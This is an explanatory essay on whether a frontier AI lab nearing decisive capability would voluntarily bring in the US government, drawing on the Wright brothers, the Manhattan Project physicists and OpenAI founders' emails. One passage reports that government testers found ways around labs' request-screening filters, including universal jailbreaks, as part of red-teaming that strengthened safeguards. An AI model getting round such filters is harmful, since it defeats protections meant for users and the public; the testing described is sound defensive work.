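# Would an AI Lab Close to Decisive Capability Bring In the Government Voluntarily?

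## What it would mean for a lab to bring in the government

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their engineers test new models, and often use them for work, before customers can use them. Engineers at one of these companies may one day find signs that an unreleased model could give its owner a lasting advantage over every rival company and over states. The company would then have to decide whether to keep the news among its executives and board or tell its investors, other labs or the government. If it chose the government, it would also have to decide which part of it to approach and how much control to offer.

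### Decisive capability

Decisive capability is AI strong enough to give whoever controls it an advantage that rivals and other states could not overcome. The idea comes from "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines that term as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Decisive capability sets a lower bar because it does not require the ability to dominate the world. Both notions are relative. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

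Decisive capability is relative, which separates it from two more familiar terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Both terms compare a system with humans, while decisive capability compares it with what everyone else has. If three labs reach AGI at about the same time, none of them has a decisive capability, but a system that could break into any computer network might be decisive even if it did nothing else well. Superintelligence is the most likely kind of AI to be decisive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure such work, describes it as a possible source of unmatched strategic advantage. Superintelligence would still stop being decisive if a second state had it a week later.

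An AI system could become decisive through its military uses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. For instance, if a model could locate a rival's missile submarines from ocean sensor data, it would undermine the rival's nuclear deterrent, which depends on those submarines staying hidden.

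The cyber route already has a partial example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), the company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If only one state had such a tool and kept the flaws secret, it could get into much of its rivals' infrastructure. Mythos Preview did not provide that advantage, partly because Anthropic shared it with defenders and partly because competitors tend to catch up. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that when such models appear, others "aren't far behind".

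Another route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little human help. A small lead could grow this way, because a lab whose models speed up its research would pull ahead of labs whose models do not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published around the start of June 2026, states plainly that recursive self-improvement has not happened yet. It also describes a test that Anthropic repeats with every release, in which the model must speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speedup, but a lab whose models made gains of that kind on its actual training runs would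 be on this route.

### Why the lab may know first

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the lab that built it, before or without any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it with a product on sale, which the world learns about from user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. A model used only inside the lab generates none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. A few places legally require AI labs to report on internal use, but Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee labs and need oversight to get that information.

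Staff may also see capabilities in a model that customers never will. Labs often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and they can let internal systems launch training runs or change experimental code.

This private period is now common for the strongest models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models the labs appear to have used internally before public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development.

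Only the lab can gather some of the evidence. In March 2026, the month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also picked out 129 moments from its researchers' working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It asked various models what they would have done next, and a separate copy of Claude judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about a fifth of the time. An outsider would have needed access to the company's records to run that comparison.

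A lab might still fail to recognize that it had decisive capability. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that labs assess internal systems less systematically than the ones they sell, in which case they would tend to discover problems only after something had gone wrong. Whether a capability is decisive also depends on what rivals have, and a lab knows no more about other labs' systems than the public does. Intelligence agencies may well know more about foreign labs.

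### Whom a lab could tell

"The government" is in practice several bodies with different jobs and, at times, opposite attitudes to the same company.

- The Department of Commerce administers many of the country's export controls. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to protect civilian systems such as banks and power plants. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
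- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and belongs to the Defense Department. Under an executive order of June 2026 it also defines which models count as "covered frontier models", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.
- The Pentagon, the Defense Department itself, wants AI for military use. Early in 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company declined to ease its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
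- The White House issues the executive orders, and its national cyber director coordinates policy on computer security.

Other departments have an interest because of the sectors they look after. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites Energy, which is responsible for the electric grid, and Treasury, for the financial system. Both could use a model like Mythos to find where companies and local governments are vulnerable.

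### Six levels of involvement

| Level | What the lab gives the state |
|---|---|
| Notice | The bare fact that a model with a certain capability exists |
| Briefing | An account of what the model can do and how the lab is handling it |
| Access for testing | Use of the model, so that officials can check for themselves |
| Power to block a release | A say over whether, when and to whom the model goes out |
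| Joint project | Shared work on the model, with government staff, money or facilities |
| Transfer of control | Ownership or direct command |

Notice, briefings and testing give the state knowledge, while a veto, a joint project or a transfer gives it power over what happens next. A lab can be willing to share knowledge but reluctant to give the state that power.

The least a lab can do is give the government notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the tasks in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. A company that used the framework only to report that a model existed would be giving notice. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview. A company official told Nextgov that before any external release, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on the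 model's full capabilities, both offensive and defensive, and held discussions with CISA and CAISI.

Government testing of AI models has become routine. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering evaluations before deployment. Government testers can find flaws that a lab has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave American and British government testers non-public versions of the filters that screen requests to their models. The testers found several ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

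The nearest case to a government power to block a release is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the model's release, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Labs and the government also work together on a small scale. About six Anthropic engineers are at the NSA to help it use Mythos, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Glasswing and Places Engineers Inside NSA*, an aggregator's summary of a Financial Times story. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a much larger joint effort, a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI, named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

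No frontier lab has transferred control to a government. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, in which the US Army took over work that civilian scientists had begun. Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he knew of no national government running its own frontier AGI effort. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or direct control of a company or its technology, would transfer control whether or not the lab agreed.

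Whether Anthropic had brought in the government over Mythos Preview by April 2026 depends on what counts as bringing it in. CISA had received a briefing but had no access to the model, Axios reported, while more than 40 companies and other organizations did. CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the NSA was using it even though the NSA's parent department had declared Anthropic a risk. Anthropic still chose who outside the company would get the model first. A promise to involve the state can be equally ambiguous. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) forecasts that, if superintelligence arrives fast, the company will probably need to "work closely with the executive branch" and with agencies of several countries, which could mean anything from a monthly briefing to a joint project.

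### When an offer is voluntary

A lab acts voluntarily when it acts before any law, order or credible threat compels it to. By this standard, a company that briefs officials because it expects Congress to legislate next year is acting voluntarily, but one that briefs them because an official has implied that its export licenses are at risk is not.

Real cases fall somewhere between the two. Executive Order 14409 asks developers for access to covered models for up to 30 days before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, so participation is formally voluntary. But when the administration made its request about GPT-5.6 later that month, it had just used export controls, the rules on what technology may go to foreigners, against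 Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI complied. No statute required it to, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the government. Tom's Hardware reported that he wrote in a memo that this was "not our preferred long-term model".

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there was any pressure. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that the company had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company withdrew the access without any such threat. Outsiders can seldom know whether a lab would have done the same if officials had no leverage over it. Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview came about two months before the executive order, which is some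 evidence that they were voluntary. But they also came after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company and the White House had told agencies to phase out its tools, so Anthropic had reasons to want allies in government.

Chinese developers are less able to refuse. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that are offered to the public and could sway opinion. The measures exempt systems that are not offered to the public, so a Chinese lab could also be the first to know that it was close to decisive capability.

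### Reasons to tell and reasons not to

A lab has several reasons to tell the government. It may be unable to protect its models from foreign spies on its own. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Government agencies can also warn banks and power companies to patch their systems before an attacker gets a similar tool. Some labs say they have a duty to involve the government. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure. A lab that comes forward early may also hope to help write the terms of the government's involvement.

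A lab has several reasons not to tell the government, starting with money. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*), and a government that learns of a model may delay its sale. Disclosure can also leak research strategy to competitors or prompt them to speed up. Founders may have their own plans for the last stage and think they would handle it better than any official. A lab that involves the government may be unable to end that involvement, since, as Bostrom notes, a host government can block products, halt development and, unless it binds itself not to, take over the company. Finally, the lab may distrust what the government would do with the technology, or doubt that elected officials would make the decisions. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of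 congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

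## Inventors who went to the state: the Wright brothers and the fission physicists

A lab that tells the government about a decisive capability cannot know how officials will respond. The Wright brothers faced the same uncertainty when they offered the US Army an airplane in 1905, as did a few physicists who warned the British and American governments between 1934 and 1940 that atomic bombs might be possible. No law or threat compelled them, so both approaches were voluntary in the sense used here. Most of the officials they approached did not believe what they were told or did not think it mattered.

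### The Wrights' offers of 1905

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, completed 105 flights in 1904 at a field outside the city. The British government was the first to show interest, and that October Lieutenant Colonel J. E. Capper visited them on its behalf and asked for a proposal. According to Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers*, a biography that reprints much of the correspondence, the brothers wrote to him in January 1905 suggesting that a government with their machine and knowledge might have a lead of several years over governments that waited for a perfected machine. They had scouting and carrying messages in mind, so they were claiming a military lead well short of decisive capability.

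The brothers wanted their own government to have the first chance. On January 18, 1905, they wrote to their congressman, Robert Nevin, offering either to sell the Army finished machines or to hand over everything they had learned, with a license to their patents, so that the government could build its own. The second option came close to a transfer of control, one of the six levels of involvement.

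The letter reached the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which reviewed new weapons for the War Department. The board's president replied that it could not pay for experiments and would consider a flying machine only after someone had made it work "without expense to the United States". The Wrights had not asked for money, and they had said that the machine flew. The board had some excuse, since it received many proposals for flying machines and had stock paragraphs for answering them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Military Airplane*, Nevin's staff had also mistakenly forwarded the letter without a cover note, and the War Department had already spent $50,000 on another inventor's failed airplane.

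In October the brothers tried again, at the urging of their friend, the engineer Octave Chanute. By then they had flown 24 miles in a single flight. The board replied with the same opening paragraph and asked for drawings detailed enough to show whether the machine was practical. The Wrights asked what performance the Army would require and whether it would want a monopoly on the invention. The board declined to set any requirements until somebody produced a machine that had flown with a person aboard.

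The Wrights could have settled the matter by flying in front of some officers, but they refused to show the machine to any government before it signed a contract, even though the buyer would owe nothing if the machine fell short. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* explains the rule as protection against copying. In December 1905 Wilbur still hoped to sell the invention "as a strict secret" (Wright 1905, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). Such a secret is hard to sell, because a buyer wants to see it before paying and may then learn enough to copy it without paying. The brothers therefore offered the state nearly everything except access for testing, which is what AI labs now grant most readily. Labs have an easier problem because an official can question a model for weeks without getting its weights, the numbers produced by training that someone would need to copy it.

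### Foreign buyers and the contract of 1908

While the US government stalled, the Wrights negotiated abroad. Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, warned that if the talks with Britain succeeded, the British war department would probably want the brothers in its service, insist on absolute secrecy and forbid them to take out patents. The Wrights and the British exchanged 24 letters over two years, and the brothers began to suspect that the British mainly wanted to keep track of their progress. In 1906 they asked Britain for $100,000 for one machine with instruction, and another $100,000 for the data needed to build more. The British attaché thought this exorbitant, and his government declined in December.

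France came closer to a deal. On December 30, 1905, the brothers signed a contract with a private syndicate that meant to give the airplane to the French military. The price was $200,000, including a $5,000 deposit. At the Wrights' insistence, the contract left them free to keep negotiating with the US government. France was then in a dispute with Germany over Morocco. After the crisis passed, French officials asked for a one-year extension and a guaranteed altitude of 600 feet. The brothers refused, and the deal collapsed.

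The American side moved only after pressure from above. In 1906 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge took up the case, and the board indicated that it would consider a proposal. The Wrights answered that they would not take the initiative again. In the spring of 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt's office forwarded a magazine clipping about them to the Secretary of War, and the board finally wrote to Dayton. The brothers asked for $100,000, more than the board could spend without Congress. The board also asked whether the United States would have exclusive use of their airplane, and the Wrights said that a recent contract ruled this out.

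That autumn Lieutenant Frank Lahm of the Army's Signal Corps, who had met the brothers in France, urged his commander to act. He called it "unfortunate" that the US Army should not be the first to acquire an American invention of clear military value, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The Wrights cut their price to $25,000. In December the Signal Corps invited bids for a machine that could carry two people, average 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour. When the Army published these requirements, according to *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, no Wright airplane had ever carried a passenger or flown faster than 35 miles an hour. The Signal Corps accepted the Wrights' bid in February 1908, three years and three weeks after their letter to Nevin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army’s Specification No. 486* adds that they had to train two men at no extra charge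 and earned a $5,000 bonus for speed. The trials began at Fort Myer, Virginia, in September 1908 and stopped after a crash killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, according to the National Archives' *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909* (2019).

The brothers kept their patents and their freedom to sell elsewhere. Three weeks after the Army accepted their bid, they signed with a second French syndicate for cash, stock and royalties. The US government could probably have had the invention to itself in 1905, but by 1908 it was one customer among several. It did, however, pay only a quarter of what the brothers had asked the year before.

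### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If an atom of some element releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, those two can set off two more atoms, which release four neutrons. In a large enough mass, the process keeps growing and releases an enormous amount of energy.

Szilard applied for a British patent in the spring of 1934. He was convinced that a chain reaction could cause violent explosions, and he did not want the idea published. Szilard (1968) explained in *Reminiscences* that British law would keep a patent secret only if the inventor assigned it to the government, so he assigned his without payment. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office rejected the patent in October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. The Admiralty then had full control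 of the idea but did nothing with it.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks that Szilard also wanted attention for his idea. He told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that a secret military patent would oblige technical and security officials to look closely at the idea, and that Szilard hoped they would then pay for experiments. Wellerstein does not blame the officials for passing it up. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog he points out that nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and that the patent relied on particles nobody had shown to exist. It did not describe a workable bomb or reactor. Szilard lost faith in it, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he canceled the withdrawal.

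An official in 1935 would have needed remarkable foresight to tell Szilard's letter from a crank's. Officials would have the same difficulty judging a lab's warning about a capability it expected but did not yet have.

### The letter to Roosevelt

By March 1939 Szilard, now in New York, had confirmed with borrowed money that splitting uranium releases neutrons. He wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep such results from the Germans. The attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published, and Szilard's colleague Enrico Fermi then saw no point in holding back. Fermi also briefed a US Navy committee that spring, but the only result was a telephone call in which a Navy adviser asked whether Fermi was a fascist. In July the same adviser told Szilard that the Navy could hardly support such research.

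Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name would carry more weight. Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939, which warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39* (Einstein, 1939) suggested only that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists, inform government departments, look into ore supplies and help raise money from private donors. The physicists were briefing the government and offering to continue, but they did not propose that it run the research. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, they wanted only "the blessing of the government", which would help them raise money from foundations.

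Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered the letter on October 11. Roosevelt set up a committee, which met on October 21. An Army colonel told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, politely replied that perhaps the Army's budget should be cut, then. The colonel agreed to the $2,000 Szilard had mentioned for graphite, which he wanted to use to slow neutrons down. The grant grew to $6,000, and the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* dates its allocation to February 1940, six months after Einstein signed the letter. Szilard recalled that in the meantime no American experiment was exploring a chain reaction in natural uranium.

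Szilard had also sought help from industry. Five days before the committee met, he asked the research director of Union Carbon and Carbide to lend him some graphite. The director said that he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money, and the company later offered only to sell Szilard the graphite.

In February 1940 Szilard lost patience and sent a journal a paper on how to build a chain reaction in uranium and graphite. He asked the editor to hold it, and proposed to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action. His biographer William Lanouette says this amounted to blackmail. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* credits the threat with producing the $6,000, which is doubtful because the committee had allocated the money before Einstein put the threat in writing on March 7. The threat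 more plausibly led to the committee's second meeting, in April.

The physicists soon learned that the government did not entirely trust them. In June the committee's chairman told a group of scientific advisers that he was dissolving the group. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was a citizen. A reorganized program under Vannevar Bush, an engineer with direct access to Roosevelt, later gave Columbia University $40,000 to continue their work, and Szilard joined the payroll that November.

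### The British memorandum and the Army's takeover

The approach to a government that did most to bring about the bomb came from Birmingham. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, wrote a memorandum on how to make a "super-bomb" from a rare form of uranium. They estimated that it would release as much energy as about 1,000 tons of dynamite and expected the blast to kill everyone across the center of a big city (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They feared that German scientists were thinking along the same lines and thought the best deterrent was a similar bomb, and they asked for no money. Peierls typed the document himself because they did not want to trust a secretary with it, according to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*.

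Frisch and Peierls's head of department passed their memorandum to the government's scientific advisers, and a committee later known as MAUD examined whether a bomb was feasible. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts that the government barred the two men from the committee because they were refugees, though they served as consultants. In the summer of 1941, MAUD reported that a bomb was feasible.

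Wellerstein considers this report, rather than Einstein's letter, the turning point in America. The chairman of the US committee did not circulate it. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to it and persuaded Bush in person. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* dates Bush's meeting with Roosevelt to October 9, 1941, and Roosevelt's approval to January 1942. In June the Army took charge of construction, and by May 1943 it ran the whole program. Wellerstein told Grace he doubts the timeline would have changed much if nobody had sent Einstein's letter, though he called this speculative. His case is good, because the committee that the letter produced was studying feasibility on a tiny budget, and by 1941 American scientists thought a bomb probably too difficult for the current war. A calculation that other experts could check changed minds once it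 reached an official with the power to act on it.

Szilard moved to the project's Chicago laboratory and lost his influence. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, distrusted him, partly because Szilard objected to rules that kept scientists from discussing each other's work. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter proposing to intern Szilard as an enemy alien. The laboratory's director talked Groves out of sending it, but Groves kept Szilard under surveillance even after security officers recommended stopping, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. In July 1945 Szilard organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Sixty-eight scientists signed the final version, but Groves opposed it and it never reached President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. After the war Szilard sought a post at a government laboratory and was rejected, largely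 because of Groves's influence.

The physicists kept little else. As late as August 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to Szilard that the Patent Office had found his American application on chain reactions allowable, but that no patent could be issued until the government declassified it. Fermi and his Italian colleagues held a patent on slowing neutrons, a process that became necessary for most uses of atomic energy. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti, 2006) traces their long dispute with US officials over royalties.

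### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

The physicists hardly needed the government's money at first, though people often say that is why they went to it. Private foundations paid for most American work on fission in 1939 and 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Szilard's group hoped to continue on private money. The state became indispensable when the work needed factories. Bush expected a bomb to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion. AI labs have reached industrial scale on private capital and large revenues, so a lab close to decisive capability would probably not need the state to pay for the last step. It might still want protection from foreign spies or permission to build power plants, but these are weaker reasons to give up control.

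Fear of Germany motivated the physicists more than money did. Several of them were refugees, they expected a war, and they had no product to lose. Lab executives speak about China in similar terms, and some no doubt mean it, but they also answer to investors and compete with other American companies. Their commercial motives resemble those of the Wrights, who preferred to sell to their own country but still wanted to be paid. The Wrights sent accounts of their flights to Britain, France and Germany to attract interest, and people at OpenAI once discussed going further and playing governments against each other.

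The labs also have more to bargain with than Szilard did. The discovery of fission was public, and British scientists could work out the bomb without him, so the Army lost little by pushing him aside. A frontier lab owns the model and employs the people who understand it, so the government would need their cooperation, at least for a while. But the government could also seize a company's finished model and working data centers, and in 1939 there was nothing comparable to seize.

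Official disbelief should be less of an obstacle now, because CAISI already tests frontier models. The Wrights and Szilard had no office whose job was to test their claims. A lab with a working system is unlikely to wait three years for an answer. But a warning about what a model might do after another six months of self-improvement would be harder to check, and officials might treat it much as the Admiralty treated Szilard's patent.

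Writers on AI argue mostly about the Manhattan Project and seldom mention the airplane. Aschenbrenner forecast a similar government-led project for AI within a few years, and the congressional commission on China has asked for one. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, electricity, steel and computing should each have had a Manhattan Project. All of them became essential to military power, yet the government mostly remained a customer. It could leave the early stages of production open because the important secrets lay in the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons were unusual because the state ran so much of the supply chain itself. These critics see AI as a raw input like electricity, which armies will combine with their own secret data and tools.

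Defenders of the analogy answer that AI, like the bomb, has a bottleneck. Training a frontier model takes huge data centers, just as making weapons-grade uranium takes huge plants. Once trained, the model is a file that a spy could steal, so the state has a reason to guard the lab as well as the weapons built with its product. Adapting a trained model to a new task has been fairly cheap, so the government has little to protect at that last step.

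The disagreement is ultimately about how much work it takes to turn a general model into a military advantage. If officials need years to do it, they can buy access to the model as the Army bought an airplane. In computer security, the work required already seems small, since Mythos Preview was a general model and still excelled at finding flaws. If a model were decisive as soon as training ended, the state would have a much stronger reason to take over the lab. Executives who expected that would have to consider the possibility of a takeover before contacting the government.

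## What the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind planned for the last stage

Years before anyone could build AGI, the founders of OpenAI and DeepMind argued, mostly in private, about who should control it. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. OpenAI (2024) published some of them itself, with redactions, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post defending its side of the case. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other at the time, but they are incomplete. In December 2018, for example, Altman told Musk that he would rather not put his fundraising plans in an email.

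Accounts of what people said in meetings depend more on memory. Many come from an investigation of Altman that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, after speaking with more than 100 people connected to him. The main source for DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine*, journalist Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of its co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

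### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. He wanted to recruit many of the field's top 50 or so researchers and have a nonprofit hold the technology for the world. The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project, but Altman gave the government only the role of making rules, which he said the project would obey and "aggressively support".

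A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Whenever it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all". In November Altman added that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Private directors could therefore have blocked a release.

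OpenAI's founders feared Hassabis most. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". By 2017 the founders had to consider the same danger at OpenAI. They had realized that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing and were discussing a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to run. In August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported to him that his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let one person control the company for the first two or three years.

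Musk called this "very annoying", but in September he described a board that would dilute his power. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but that would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He wanted about a quarter of the influence in the long run. Directors would need a deep understanding of technology and strong morals, and many seats would go to investors and allies. He did not mention a seat for any government.

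A week later Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk that they no longer trusted the arrangement. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that he would probably keep control once the company made real progress, whatever he intended now. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, since otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup, and he ended the discussions.

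Brockman and Sutskever's argument applies equally to a promise to bring in the government. An executive may sincerely intend to share control and then change his mind when the technology works, because by then he has much more to give up. Sutskever later came to distrust Altman as well and, according to Marantz in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, thought Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button". Sutskever and three other board members fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

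### Asking Washington for money

One of the emails does include the government in the last stage. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)".

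Brockman might have meant that the government would fund, guard or own the work, but the next passage is blacked out in the published version. Protection was probably part of the idea, since Musk had just raised the danger of Chinese theft. Funding may have been too. Nine days earlier Sutskever had written that less than $10 billion of hardware should ultimately be enough to build AGI, but even a fraction of that was a huge sum for an organization with 55 employees. Musk answered only that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss. In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a long memo on OpenAI's future, and its public parts mention the government only as a recipient of "trusted, unbiased policy advice". Altman still raised the idea in 2026, when he said that AGI might be better as a government project.

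Altman was also talking to US intelligence officials. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* summarizes Farrow and Marantz's reporting on these meetings. Starting in 2017, Altman repeatedly told officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When they asked how he knew, he said, "I've heard things". One official looked into the claim and concluded that Altman had made it up and was using it as "a sales pitch". The summary includes no reply from Altman.

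This is one unnamed official's recollection, reported second-hand, and Altman may have believed what he said. The article Musk had forwarded described a real Chinese strategy, but a plan to lead an industry by 2030 is very different from a crash program to build AGI. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt included a claim about German uranium sales that officials could check, while Altman offered nothing comparable.

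Altman went to these officials voluntarily, years before OpenAI had a model that a military would want. But he was telling them about a supposed rival, and he wanted money. If they came to see him as a salesman, he may have made it harder for OpenAI to convince them of a real breakthrough later.

### The countries plan

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders also discussed raising money from several governments at once. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on AI safety. According to the New Yorker investigation, Brockman instead proposed that OpenAI profit by getting rival states, among them China and Russia, to compete for its technology, possibly in an auction. Staff called this the "countries plan".

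Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. The countries would be better off if none of them paid, but any country that refused would worry that a rival was buying the lead, so each would pay to be safe. Clark said this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Hedley understood the reasoning to be that the same approach had worked for nuclear weapons. He told the reporters that nobody disputed his premise that they were discussing selling Vladimir Putin perhaps the most destructive technology ever invented.

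A junior researcher who heard the plan at a company meeting remembered thinking it was "completely fucking insane", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman cared more about losing staff than about the risk of a war between great powers.

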